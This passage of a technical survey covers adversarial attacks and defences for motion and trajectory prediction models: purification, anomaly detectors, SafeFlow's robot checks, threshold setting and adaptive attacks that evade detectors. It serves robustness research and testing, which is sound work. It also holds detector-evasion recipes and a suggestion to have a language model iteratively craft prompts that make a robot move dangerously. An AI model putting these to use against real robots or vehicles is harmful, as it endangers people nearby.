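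Near any real pose, an attacker's change has one part that leads off the motion manifold and another that runs along it. A perfect reconstruction removes only the first part, so a change made deliberately along the manifold survives intact. Cohan and van de Panne compressed 66 numbers per frame to 16 with little loss, so if the manifold has about 16 dimensions, a change in a random direction keeps about √(16/66), or 49%, of its length after reconstruction.

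Real autoencoders also blur unusual movements, and an attacker can fool the encoder because it is itself a neural network. A small change to the input might produce a large change in the code, and the reconstruction would then be a smooth, natural motion that is further from the original than the attacked input was.

### Adding noise and then removing it

The diffusion version replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model trained on clean motion. Instead of starting from pure noise, the defender adds noise to the input x up to a chosen time t:

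x_t = √a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × noise

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end, so a later t means less of the original motion and more noise. The model then removes the noise step by step to produce a clean motion. DiffPure (2022) made this approach well known as a defence for image classifiers. The attack is much smaller than the movement, so the noise should mask it first, and the diffusion model then fills in the lost detail using what it learned from clean data.

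If t is too small, the attack survives, but if t is too large, the noise also hides parts of the movement, and the model replaces them with something plausible that the person never did. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) found this pattern in image classifiers, where moderate noise gave the best protection because more noise reduced accuracy on clean images and less made the attack easier.

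The 3-millimetre pose attack has a total length of 77 millimetres, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres leaves the attacked motion nearly eight standard deviations from the original. In principle, a network could still tell the two apart easily. Hiding an attack of this length, whatever its shape, would take noise of roughly 77 millimetres per coordinate. That much noise would also hide a flick of the wrist or the exact moment a heel touches the ground, though a stride would survive because it is larger and lasts for many frames.

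A lower noise level may be enough if the attack looks nothing like movement, since the diffusion model will tend to remove it anyway. The only way to find out is to try several values of t and, for each, measure the error on clean inputs, the error under an attack on the whole system, and how often the rebuilt clip still shows the same action. The newest frame, where attacks do the most damage, needs a separate check.

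### Attacking through the purifier

Diffusion purification at first seemed very hard to break. Kang and colleagues attribute this to three practical obstacles for the attacker. Purification can run a large network hundreds of times, which amounts to a network thousands of layers deep, so gradients tend to vanish or explode. Storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. The noise also differs on every run, so the gradient does too. Earlier attackers often avoided these problems by treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, which gave poor results.

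*DiffAttack* deals with each obstacle in turn. To save memory, it stores only the partly noised images and recalculates one step of the network at a time as it works backwards, which uses less than a tenth of the memory. To cope with the randomness, it purifies the same image several times and averages. To get a useful gradient, it adds a second goal at many points along the way. At each noise level there is one image from the noising phase and one from the denoising phase, and the attack pushes them apart:

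maximise the average over t of w_t × distance(x_t, x′_t)

Here x_t is the image on the way to full noise, x′_t is the image at the same noise level during denoising, and w_t is a weight. The purifier then rebuilds the wrong image, and the classifier fails on it.

Compared with the best earlier attacks, *DiffAttack* reduced the accuracy of purified classifiers by over 20% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and by over 10% on the larger images of ImageNet. Much of purification's apparent strength had therefore come from the difficulty of computing the gradient. The defence retained some value, since even the stronger attack's success depended on the amount of noise.

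These results come from image classifiers, but a motion purifier would probably be easier to attack in this way. A pose history is far smaller than an image, and a fast motion model may use only tens of steps. Both differences reduce the memory and depth that made the attack awkward on images.

### Denoisers for trajectories

A learned purifier also has to beat a simple filter by enough to justify the extra work. Bahari and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on pedestrian paths and compared it with three standard methods by adding random noise to clean paths and measuring how much remained. With noise of 0.40, a moving average left 0.29, a Wiener filter (a 1940s method that adapts to the estimated noise level) left 0.26, and the diffusion model left 0.24. With noise of 0.08, the diffusion model and the Wiener filter did equally well. On short paths with random noise, the learned model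 is only slightly better than the Wiener filter.

Denoising was more useful as part of randomised smoothing. Bahari and colleagues put the denoiser between the added noise and the predictor, so that the predictor received paths closer to those it was trained on. At the same final displacement error of 1.2 metres, this shrank the certified bound from 1.20 to 0.78 metres on either side of the prediction. The certificate remains valid because it applies to the denoiser and the predictor as a single model. Purification alone does not provide this guarantee.

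The denoiser also helped a simulated robot move through a crowd. Random noise of 0.2 raised the robot's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and the denoiser lowered it to 15.1%. An attacker would choose changes that the denoiser handles badly, so the denoiser could help much less against a deliberate attack.

### Motion-cleanup models as purifiers

Animators already have models that repair damaged motion capture, and these might serve as ready-made purifiers. *CleanMDM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It uses flow matching in the latent space of an autoencoder to turn a damaged clip into a clean one. An animator can guide it with keyframes or a text description, or let it find and repair the damage unaided.

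To train CleanMDM, the researchers damaged random stretches of clean clips with four kinds of fault: jittering joints, sliding feet, sideways drift and floating above the ground. In tests on faults like these, CleanMDM left an average joint error of 18 millimetres, compared with 59 for an earlier model, StableMotion. CleanMDM also improved some real recordings made from video, which had faults beyond the four in its training.

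A defender can reasonably expect such a model to remove visible jitter, and with it the crudest attacks, but any further protection would need testing. The main experiments include no attacker. The training faults are large enough to see and confined to part of a clip, whereas Duan and colleagues changed every frame by a few millimetres. The faults are also random, while an attacker can search for changes that the cleanup model preserves.

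After cleanup, joints were still about 18 millimetres from their true positions on average, six times as far as a 3-millimetre attack would move any coordinate. Much of this error came from the overall position of the body; with that removed, it was about 9 millimetres. These errors are probably less harmful than an attack of the same size, because nobody chose them to mislead the next model. But they show that a cleanup model can produce a convincing motion without recovering the original to within a few millimetres.

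Smooth output can also be inaccurate. On a set of kung fu clips, StableMotion produced less jitter than CleanMDM but moved the joints much further from the original recording (128 millimetres, compared with 69). Li and colleagues found that it had smoothed the clips so heavily that the actions changed. In a tornado kick, the spin became weaker and the foot floated. A robot that used the rebuilt clip to predict the person's next movement would be basing its prediction on a distorted kick. An optional final step in CleanMDM causes a milder version of the same problem. It fixes the contact between feet and ground and reduces jitter to the level of real motion, but raises the average joint error from 18 to 45 millimetres.

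CleanMDM accepts a confidence weight for each frame, which would be useful in a defence. It keeps the frames with high weights and rebuilds those with low ones. In animation, a person or a fault detector supplies the weights, but a security system could get them from a tampering detector. Most clean inputs would then pass through almost unchanged, and the protection would depend on how well the detector identifies altered frames.

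## Building a detector for off-manifold inputs

A cleanup model that rebuilds only the suspicious frames needs a detector to find them. The detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and flags x if s(x) exceeds a threshold. Its builder has to decide what to measure, what data to fit the detector to, where to set the threshold and how to test the result.

Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparisons but a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector will cause in use.

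### Physical rules

The cheapest scores come from physics and anatomy and need no training. The acceleration rule described in the section on filtering measures how much a car's acceleration varies:

s(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖aₜ − ā‖²

where aₜ is the acceleration at step t, ā is its average and T is the number of steps. The equivalent for a skeleton is bone-length drift, the largest relative change in any bone during the clip:

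s(x) = the maximum, over bones b and frames t, of |length of b at t − usual length of b| / usual length of b

Moving the two ends of a 25-centimetre forearm by 3 millimetres in opposite directions along the bone changes its length by 2.4%. Motion capture fitted to a rigid skeleton keeps bone lengths constant, so a threshold of 1% would catch this change without false alarms. A system that estimates poses from video may let a forearm vary by more than 2.4% on clean inputs, in which case the check can't distinguish this change from normal variation. The check also doesn't work on inputs that consist of joint angles, because they don't include bone lengths. It has to run before any normalisation step that resets bone lengths, because that step removes the change.

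A joint-limit rule scores an input by how far, in degrees, any joint exceeds its anatomical range. Like clipping, this rule does little against small attacks, except on joints already near their limits. It is better at catching tracking failures.

The acceleration rule is very sensitive to frame rate. If each recorded position has an independent error of 5 centimetres, the computed acceleration has an error of about 0.5 m/s² at two positions per second and 12 m/s² at ten. A rule that works at a low frame rate can therefore fail at a high one, unless the builder computes acceleration over longer intervals.

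An attacker who knows these rules can easily satisfy all of them. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* describes its control-based attacks as hard to detect with simple filters.

### Classifiers trained on attacks

A builder can train a classifier on clean and adversarial examples instead of writing rules. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* for cars in Argoverse, a dataset of city driving with ten positions per second. One of their two white-box attacks on a trajectory predictor maximised the average prediction error in any direction, and the other pushed the prediction sideways.

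Their best detector starts with 128 features from a trajectory-prediction network, which also takes the road map and nearby cars as input. A second network compresses these features into a code of 32 numbers. It is trained with contrastive learning, which moves the codes of clean scenes closer together and the codes of attacked scenes away from them. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the two groups, then classifies each scene as clean or attacked.

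The table gives the AUC for detecting the any-direction attack, for each attack the classifier was trained on. The "driving behaviour" version compresses the features into a code that includes the car's intended direction and how closely it follows the car ahead.

| Features given to the classifier | Trained on the same attack | Trained on the sideways attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compressed code | 0.86 | 0.58 |
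| Code with driving behaviour | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Contrastive code | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The classifier with the ordinary code learned to recognise one attack but did little better than guessing on the other. Describing the scene in terms of driving behaviour prevented most of that drop in performance. A support vector machine using only the car's accelerations reached just 0.63 even when trained on the same attack it was tested on, so the road and surrounding traffic seem to provide much of the useful information.

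These figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. Both attacks use the same gradient method on the same kind of predictor, so the right-hand column shows results for only a slightly different attack. Jiao and colleagues also kept only attacks that caused a sideways error of more than 1.5 metres or an ADE of more than 5 metres. The false lane change described earlier caused hard braking with an average error of only 1.27 metres, so it would probably have been excluded. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, also need some caution, because they fixed recall at 0.8, which limits F1 to 0.89, but reported an F1 of 0.99 for one detector.

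### Reconstruction error

A builder with no attack examples can train on clean data alone. The usual approach is to rebuild the input with an autoencoder, as in purification, and measure the difference:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Here E is the encoder and D the decoder. After training on clean motion, they should rebuild clean motion well and unfamiliar motion badly.

Jiao and colleagues also built a detector of this kind, with a code of ten numbers. Three describe whether the car is going straight, left or right, one describes the time gap to the car ahead, and six are free. The detector's AUC was 0.81 for the any-direction attack and 0.83 for the sideways attack, or 0.77 and 0.79 on the newer Argoverse 2 dataset. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean examples, scored only 0.54–0.64 on the raw paths. Training on clean data therefore worked less well than training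 on the right attack, but much better than training an ordinary classifier on the wrong one.

Jiping Fan, Zhenpo Wang and Guoqiang Li presented another unsupervised detector for adversarial trajectories at the 2024 INDIN conference, in *A Novel Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Method on Adversarial Attacks for Autonomous Vehicles Trajectory Prediction*. The detector is a way to keep a self-driving car from being misled by another driver, according to *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, which calls other systematic defences for trajectory predictors largely unexplored.

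The same researchers have also worked on attacks. In *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fan, Wang and Li (2024) trained one network to generate adversarial paths and another to distinguish them from real driving. The second network is a detector, so the training favours paths that can evade one.

Reconstruction error can miss an attack if the autoencoder is too powerful or too weak. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of detectors on a simulated lunar lander, that a powerful autoencoder can rebuild abnormal inputs with little error. A weak autoencoder makes errors of its own, which hide the attack. Suppose it rebuilds clean clips with a typical error of 9 millimetres per coordinate. An attack that adds a 3-millimetre change unrelated to this error raises it to √(9² + 3²), or about 9.5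 millimetres. The difference in error between an easy walk and a difficult spin is likely to be larger than that 0.5-millimetre increase.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, found that reconstruction error was no better than guessing at recognising unfamiliar cities and weather in a large driving dataset called Shifts. Its AUC was 0.50. Their alternative splits the recorded past into two halves and trains a decoder to predict the second half from the first. The score is the size of the gradient of the prediction error L with respect to h, the input to the decoder's last layer:

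s(x) = ‖∂L/∂h‖

A large gradient means the network's internal description of the scene would have to change a lot to fit what actually happened. This score reached an AUC of 0.71, while the prediction error reached only 0.51. The method leaves the original predictor unchanged, so a defender can add it to a finished system. However, De Vita and colleagues did not test it on adversarial inputs.

### Likelihood and diffusion scores

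Some generative models estimate a probability density p(x), which is high where training examples are common. The natural score is

s(x) = −log p(x)

Kernel density estimation, one of the simplest methods, places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps together. It works poorly with many dimensions because almost every new input is far from every bump. De Vita and colleagues applied it to the internal features of a trajectory predictor. Its AUC was 0.71 for recognising cars that were faster than any in the training data, but only about 0.56 for turns that the researchers had removed from the training data. A detector based on a normalising flow, a network that computes densities directly, scored about 0.51 on the Shifts dataset.

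A less obvious flaw of likelihood is that the most likely input may be nothing like a real one. Suppose a pose history had 660 independent numbers, each following a bell curve. If we measure how many standard deviations each number is from its mean and add up the squares, nearly all real samples total between about 590 and 730. An input with every number exactly at its mean totals zero and has the highest density. An attacker can therefore make a movement look more normal by making it blander. Flagging unusually low totals as well as high ones closes this gap but adds some false alarms.

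Diffusion models do not usually give a density directly, but a builder can use the error they make in removing noise. The detector adds known noise e to the input, asks the model to estimate it and measures the mistake:

s(x) = the average, over noise e and noise levels t, of ‖e − ê(xₜ, t)‖²

Here xₜ is the noisy input and ê is the model's estimate of the noise. The score is sensitive to fine detail such as jitter at low noise levels and to the plausibility of the overall movement at high ones. It varies between noise draws, so the detector needs many draws, each requiring another run of the network.

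### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean μ of the training data and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

s(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If step length and walking speed have a correlation of 0.9, a person whose step length and speed are both one standard deviation above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0 from the mean. A person with the same step length whose speed is one standard deviation below average has a distance of 4.5, because that combination is rare even though neither value is unusual by itself.

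Dividing a feature by its spread in the training data can make a motion model more vulnerable when that feature hardly varies (see the section on normalisation). The same division helps a detector, because it makes even a small change to such a feature stand out. But slightly different sensors could cause the same change without any attack. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, as Mittag and colleagues do, limits this sensitivity and keeps the inverse stable when there are few training examples.

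The method assumes that clean data forms a single elliptical cloud. If the training data contains walks and cartwheels, a blend of the two lies near the overall mean and gets a low score, even though nobody moves that way. A builder can reduce this problem by fitting a separate mean for each kind of movement, or by measuring distance in an embedding, the list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent an input. Using an embedding also lets the method handle text prompts.

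### SafeFlow's checks on a humanoid robot

*SafeFlow* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a detector for an actual motion generator. The system controls a Unitree G1 humanoid robot from text commands. 6.25 times per second, a flow-matching model generates the next eight frames from the command and the last two frames. A separate controller then makes the robot follow the generated motion.

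The first check measures the Mahalanobis distance of the prompt in the embedding space of CLIP, a network trained to match text with images. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the training prompts' distances, so 5% of those prompts would fail.

The second check looks for instability in the generator. The flow-matching model has a velocity field v, which determines how a latent code z moves from noise towards a finished motion. The detector nudges z by a tiny amount δ in 16 random directions ε₁ to ε₁₆ and measures how the velocity along each direction changes:

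gₘ = εₘ · (v(z + δεₘ) − v(z)) / δ

The score is the standard deviation of these 16 sensitivities, and the system rejects any motion that scores above 5. If all the sensitivities are 2, the score is 0, but if half are 12 and half are −8, the score is 10 even though the average is still 2. In the second case, the generator responds very differently depending on which way its code is pushed.

Finally, the system rejects any motion that exceeds the robot's limits on joint position, velocity or acceleration. If an input or motion fails any of the three checks, the robot stands still and waits for the next command. The generator takes 11 milliseconds, and the checks add about 4 more, nearly all of it for the 16 nudges.

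To test the first check, Cho and colleagues had a language model write 100 prompts with actions missing from the training data, such as "levitate", and 100 with extreme acrobatics, such as "flying tornado kick". They compared these with 2,362 ordinary prompts from BABEL, the dataset used to train the generator.

| Threshold | Unseen actions rejected | Extreme acrobatics rejected | Ordinary prompts rejected |
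|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 91% | 77% | 3.7% |
| 90th percentile | 95% | 93% | 9.4% |

These are good results for a test that takes so little computation. The evidence for the instability score is weaker. Motions with higher scores were harder for the robot to follow, even when the prompt was ordinary. But the score's AUC for predicting falls was only 0.617 with the main controller, slightly better than the 0.592 for the average sensitivity. With other controllers it was as high as 0.899. Cho and colleagues give no false positive rate for this check and no rejection rate for the three checks together. They do show the robot ignoring a request for a double backflip, standing still and then carrying on with later commands.

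The paper's most prominent number, a 98.6% success rate, is the share of simulated trials on ordinary prompts in which the robot finished without falling. An earlier system called TextOp reached 80.6%. The improvement comes from a generator trained to respect physical limits, not from the detector.

None of the tests included a deliberate attack. The language model generated unusual prompts, but they were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker might not need an unusual prompt, since the robot carries out "punch" and "boxing" on request. Fluent, roundabout prompts like those of ALERT-Motion could also be close to ordinary captions in CLIP's embedding space, though nobody has measured this.

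The instability check is also limited as a defence because it makes small changes to the generator's latent code, whereas an attacker changes the prompt or the pose history. A generator could be stable under small changes to its latent code and still be very sensitive to a particular change in its input.

### Choosing the clean data

Every detector except a fixed physical rule takes its definition of normal from its training data. That data should come from the same sensors and processing as the inputs in use. A detector fitted to studio motion capture may flag everything from a webcam.

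Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish inputs that a system was never meant to handle from those it should handle but has rarely encountered in training. For a traffic-sign reader built for Europe, a Chinese sign belongs to the first group and a rare European sign to the second, but a detector may give both the same score. For a warehouse robot, a cartwheel might be outside the intended use, but a worker with a limp is not. The builder has to find such people and include them in the detector's training data, or the detector will raise an alarm whenever they walk past.

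To set the threshold, the builder also needs clean data that the detector wasn't trained on. An autoencoder reconstructs its training clips better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training clips would be too low and cause too many false alarms. Splitting the data by person or recording session is safer than splitting by frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### Setting the threshold

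The simplest way to set the threshold is to choose an acceptable false positive rate and take the corresponding percentile of the scores on clean inputs. For a rate of 1%, that is the 99th percentile. This method has the advantage of requiring no attack examples, so the threshold does not depend on guesses about the attacker.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on how often the detector runs. A check on every generated segment, like SafeFlow's instability check, runs 22,500 times an hour, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would stop the robot about 22 times an hour. Limiting false stops to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate of about one in 180,000. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent clean inputs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of one in 180,000 would therefore take 540,000 segments, or 24 hours of clean motion,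 without a false alarm, and more in practice because neighbouring segments are not independent.

Setting the threshold very high avoids false alarms but delays real ones. In the lunar-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault. The detector with the best average AUC (0.874) predicts the next state and measures the error. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. On average, it took 272 of the remaining 334 time steps to raise an alarm, counting episodes in which it never did. A detector based on simple statistics of recent movement had a slightly lower AUC (0.839) but took 49 steps.

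A single threshold can also spread false alarms unevenly across types of motion. If cartwheels make up 5% of the clean data, an overall false positive rate of 1% could mean the detector flags a fifth of all cartwheels and nothing else. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that trajectory predictors have distinct periods of low and high error as driving conditions change. They adjust the threshold to the current period and report fewer false alarms and shorter detection delays. However, if the threshold rises in difficult conditions, an attacker has a reason to imitate those conditions.

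Guo and Su's method builds on the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small signs of trouble over time:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the latest prediction error, ν is its usual value and k is an allowance for normal variation. If the usual error is 10 centimetres and the allowance is 5, an attack that raises the error to 25 centimetres adds 10 centimetres to the total at every step. With a threshold of 50 centimetres, the alarm goes off when the sixth such error arrives. A single error of 40 centimetres adds only 25, and the total falls again once errors return to normal.

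Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitoring suits attacks that have to mislead a predictor for several seconds. According to *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), detectors that judge each frame separately transfer poorly from images to trajectories because small errors accumulate. But CUSUM can only measure a prediction error once the predicted moment has arrived, which may be too late to avoid braking. It also needs careful tuning. The basic version in the lunar-lander benchmark had an average AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

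Combining detectors also changes the false positive rate. If any one of three checks can reject an input, as in SafeFlow, the combined rate can be as high as the sum of their individual rates. Requiring all three to flag an input before rejecting it reduces false positives, but then an attacker only has to evade one.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 27%, as the acceleration rule for cars does. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 88 of the 100 adversarial ones but also flags 26,973 of the 99,900 clean ones. A flagged input therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being adversarial.

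The general formula is

clean inputs flagged per attack caught = (false positive rate × clean share) / (true positive rate × adversarial share)

Catching every attack would only reduce the number of false alarms per attack caught from 307 to 270. Reducing that number to one would require lowering the false positive rate from 27% to about 0.09%. If attacks were a thousand times rarer, the same detector would flag about 300,000 clean inputs for each attack it caught.

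The same calculation helps in choosing between SafeFlow's two thresholds. If one prompt in a thousand asked for extreme acrobatics, the 95th-percentile threshold would reject about 48 ordinary prompts for each acrobatic one, and the 90th-percentile threshold about 101. The stricter 90th-percentile threshold may still be worthwhile if a fall would damage the robot and a rejected user can rephrase.

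A detector with a high AUC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when faults are rare. For one fault in the lunar-lander benchmark, the best detector had an AUC of 0.927, but to catch 95% of the faulty time steps, it had to flag 17% of the clean ones. If one time step in a thousand were faulty, it would raise about 180 false alarms for each correct one.

For most motion systems, nobody knows what share of inputs is adversarial, and that share can change over time. A robot might receive none for a year and then hundreds in an afternoon. A builder should therefore work through several possible rates and decide whether the system could tolerate the false alarms if no attack ever came. False alarms are much easier to tolerate if a flag triggers light smoothing rather than an emergency stop.

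### Testing the detector

A useful test starts with clean inputs that are difficult, such as dancing, falls, poor lighting and people who move unusually. Reporting the false positive rate separately for each group shows which users would get the most false alarms.

The clean and adversarial examples should also match in everything except the attack, because other differences can inflate a detector's AUC. One of Mittag and colleagues' detectors, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUC of 0.901 when they compared time steps after a fault with time steps before it. However, its score also rose late in flights without any fault. When they compared faulty and clean flights at the same time steps, the AUC fell to 0.539. For motion clips, the safest comparison is between each adversarial clip and its own original.

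The attacks should cover a range of sizes, including small ones. In the lunar-lander benchmark, a fault that scaled the lander's movements was easy to detect at high severity. At the lowest severity tested, the AUC fell from 0.927 to 0.608, and catching 95% of faulty time steps meant flagging 70% of clean ones. The test should also include at least one kind of attack the builder did not use in training, because Jiao and colleagues' classifier with the ordinary code seemed to work well until it was tested on one.

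For each attack, the builder can then report the true positive rate at the chosen threshold, the delay before the alarm and the damage done by undetected attacks. A detector that misses 10% of attacks may be adequate if those attacks move the prediction by a few centimetres, but not if they cause a crash.

### Why success on unusual inputs proves little about attacks

Most research on unusual inputs concerns those that arise by accident. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings, heavier rain than the designers expected and gaps in the training data. If a detector catches 99% of these problems, nothing makes the 1% it misses especially likely to occur.

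An attacker can look for it. Instead of drawing an unusual input at random, the attacker solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε and s(x + d) ≤ threshold

The 99% detection rate is an average over accidental disturbances such as fog and sensor faults. An attacker needs only one input that satisfies both conditions and does enough harm, and the average does not show how hard such an input is to find, if one exists.

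A detector can also perform differently on accidental shifts and on attacks. Reconstruction error was useless for recognising unfamiliar cities and weather in tests by De Vita and colleagues, but Jiao and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.8 with it on adversarial paths. The two groups used different datasets and models, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that testing a detector on unfamiliar conditions can't replace testing it on attacks, or vice versa.

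Some changes are hard to detect from any single frame. One timing fault in the lunar-lander benchmark replaced each observation with a real one from up to ten steps earlier. Because every state was real, detectors that judged each state separately had no anomaly to detect. The best detector compared each state with the previous state and action, but it reached an AUC of only 0.697, even though the fault was not designed to evade detection.

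SafeFlow's prompt test uses a language model to generate unusual actions. A tester could adapt it to simulate an adversary by asking the language model for prompts that make the robot move dangerously, returning the detector's score after each attempt and letting the language model try again.

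## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Many of the tests described so far used attacks designed for the undefended model. They measure how much of an old attack a defence removes, but an attacker who learns about the defence can design a new one. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that this attack should be designed after the defence is complete, much as researchers hold back test data until a model has been trained.

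In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a defence for image classifiers that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it, the image equivalent of a moving average over frames. When they computed attacks on the classifier alone, blurring stopped 80% of them. They then treated the blur as the classifier's first layer and attacked the two together. The changes needed to fool the classifier were no larger than without the blur, so the blur gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it.

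A motion filter can fail in the same way. In the earlier example of a five-frame moving average, the attacker only had to replace the 8 Hz wobble with a 1 Hz one.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility". That may be slightly harsh for robots and cars, since some attackers will reuse a published attack, but passing such a test is only a minimum requirement for a defence.

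### Deciding what the attacker knows

The tester first writes down the threat model, including what the attacker knows. Following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, the tester assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input can be such a secret, provided the attacker knows its distribution.

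A detector's threshold is hard to keep secret. An attacker who can adjust an input's score smoothly and see whether the system accepts it can locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the range of possible scores by halving that range ten times.

Some gaps in the attacker's knowledge weaken the attack only slightly. A driver who plans an adversarial path cannot know exactly where the surrounding traffic will be. Zhang and colleagues tested this on one predictor by making the attacker forecast the other road users' movements for the next three seconds. The predictor's errors were still 95% as large as those caused by an attacker who knew the movements in advance.

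### Attacking every step together

The attack should account for every part of the defended system. The tester computes how the final error depends on the raw input, working backwards through the generator, the cleaning step and the normalisation. The perturbation budget applies to the raw input because the attacker controls that input.

Some cleaning steps have no useful gradient. If a defence rounds every position to the nearest centimetre, for example, a very small change to a position usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no guidance. But a change of several millimetres can still alter the model's input.

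Athalye and colleagues solve this problem with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. The tester runs the real cleaning step P when computing the output, but replaces it with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. If P changes its input only slightly, the replacement can be a function that changes nothing:

gradient of f(P(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f(z) with respect to z, at z = P(x)

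The attacker should use the replacement only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, their attacks became much weaker or failed completely.

Computing gradients as if the cleaning step changed nothing works for rounding but worked poorly for diffusion purifiers, as described earlier. The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) still lists incorrect gradients through diffusion purification among the problems in evaluating defences. A tester should therefore use the exact gradient where possible.

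Randomness is another obstacle, because a gradient computed from one random draw may be useless for the next. The standard solution, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over N draws:

average gradient ≈ (1/N) × Σᵢ gradient of f(x, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is one set of random numbers. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of an image classifier.

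An attack on a randomised defence should use new random draws at every step. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. The designers called a broader attack "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one with new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to zero.

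### Combining output error and detector score

If the system also has a detector, the attack has to cause a large error without raising an alarm. A tester can combine the two goals in one objective:

maximise (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f(P(x + d, rᵢ), rᵢ), y) − λ × max(0, s(x + d) − τ) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The first part is the average output error over N runs of the defended system, where y is the correct motion. To simulate an attacker who wants a particular motion, the tester replaces the error with the negative of the distance between the output and that motion.

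The second part is a penalty for being detected. It is zero when the input passes and grows as the detector's score, s, rises above its threshold, τ. If the detector checks the cleaned input or the generated motion, the tester computes s on that instead. A system with several detectors needs a penalty for each.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two goals. If L is in metres and λ is 0.1, each point of score above the threshold cancels 10 centimetres of error. Nobody knows the best value in advance, so a tester has to try several.

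Even then, the search can miss an attack that exists. Many attacks use the simpler penalty λ × s(x + d), which keeps rewarding a lower score after the input has passed the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its budget on a goal it has already met. The max in the objective above prevents this waste, but the attack can still keep increasing the error on an input that the detector flags.

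A simple way to attack a classifier and its detector together is to pursue one goal at a time. At each step, the attacker tries to change the classifier's answer if it is still right, and to lower the detector's score if it is already wrong. Motion models have no label to show when to switch goals, so a tester has to choose an error that counts as success, such as an average deviation of half a lane.

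The two goals may also pull in opposite directions, so that each step undoes the last. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore remove the conflicting part of the step:

step direction = u − ((u · v) / (v · v)) × v

Here u is the gradient for the current goal and v is the gradient for the other. A small step in this direction advances the current goal and leaves the other almost unchanged.

They tried these methods on four image detectors that nobody had broken before. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen wrong label without being detected, when changes were limited to 1% of the pixel range and the detectors had a false positive rate of 5%.

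| What the detector examines | Original tests | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of weaknesses planted to lure attackers | 2% | 100% |
| Activity inside the classifier | At most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | At most 9% | 93% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

With changes of up to 3%, the best attack on each detector succeeded every time. Even when the defender rejected half of all clean images, 62–98% of these attacks succeeded. The result for the neighbouring-pixel detector is less direct, because the researchers rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of the original classifier.

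### The record in image classification

Between 2017 and 2021, four studies of image classifiers re-tested 36 published defences and at least partly broke 34. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these studies.

| Study | Defences tested | Defences broken | Main weakness of the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | 10 | Weak attacks that did not target the detector |
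| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | Misleading gradients |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Incomplete adaptive attacks |
| Bryniarski and colleagues, 2021 | 4 detectors | 4 | Attacks that handled the two goals badly |

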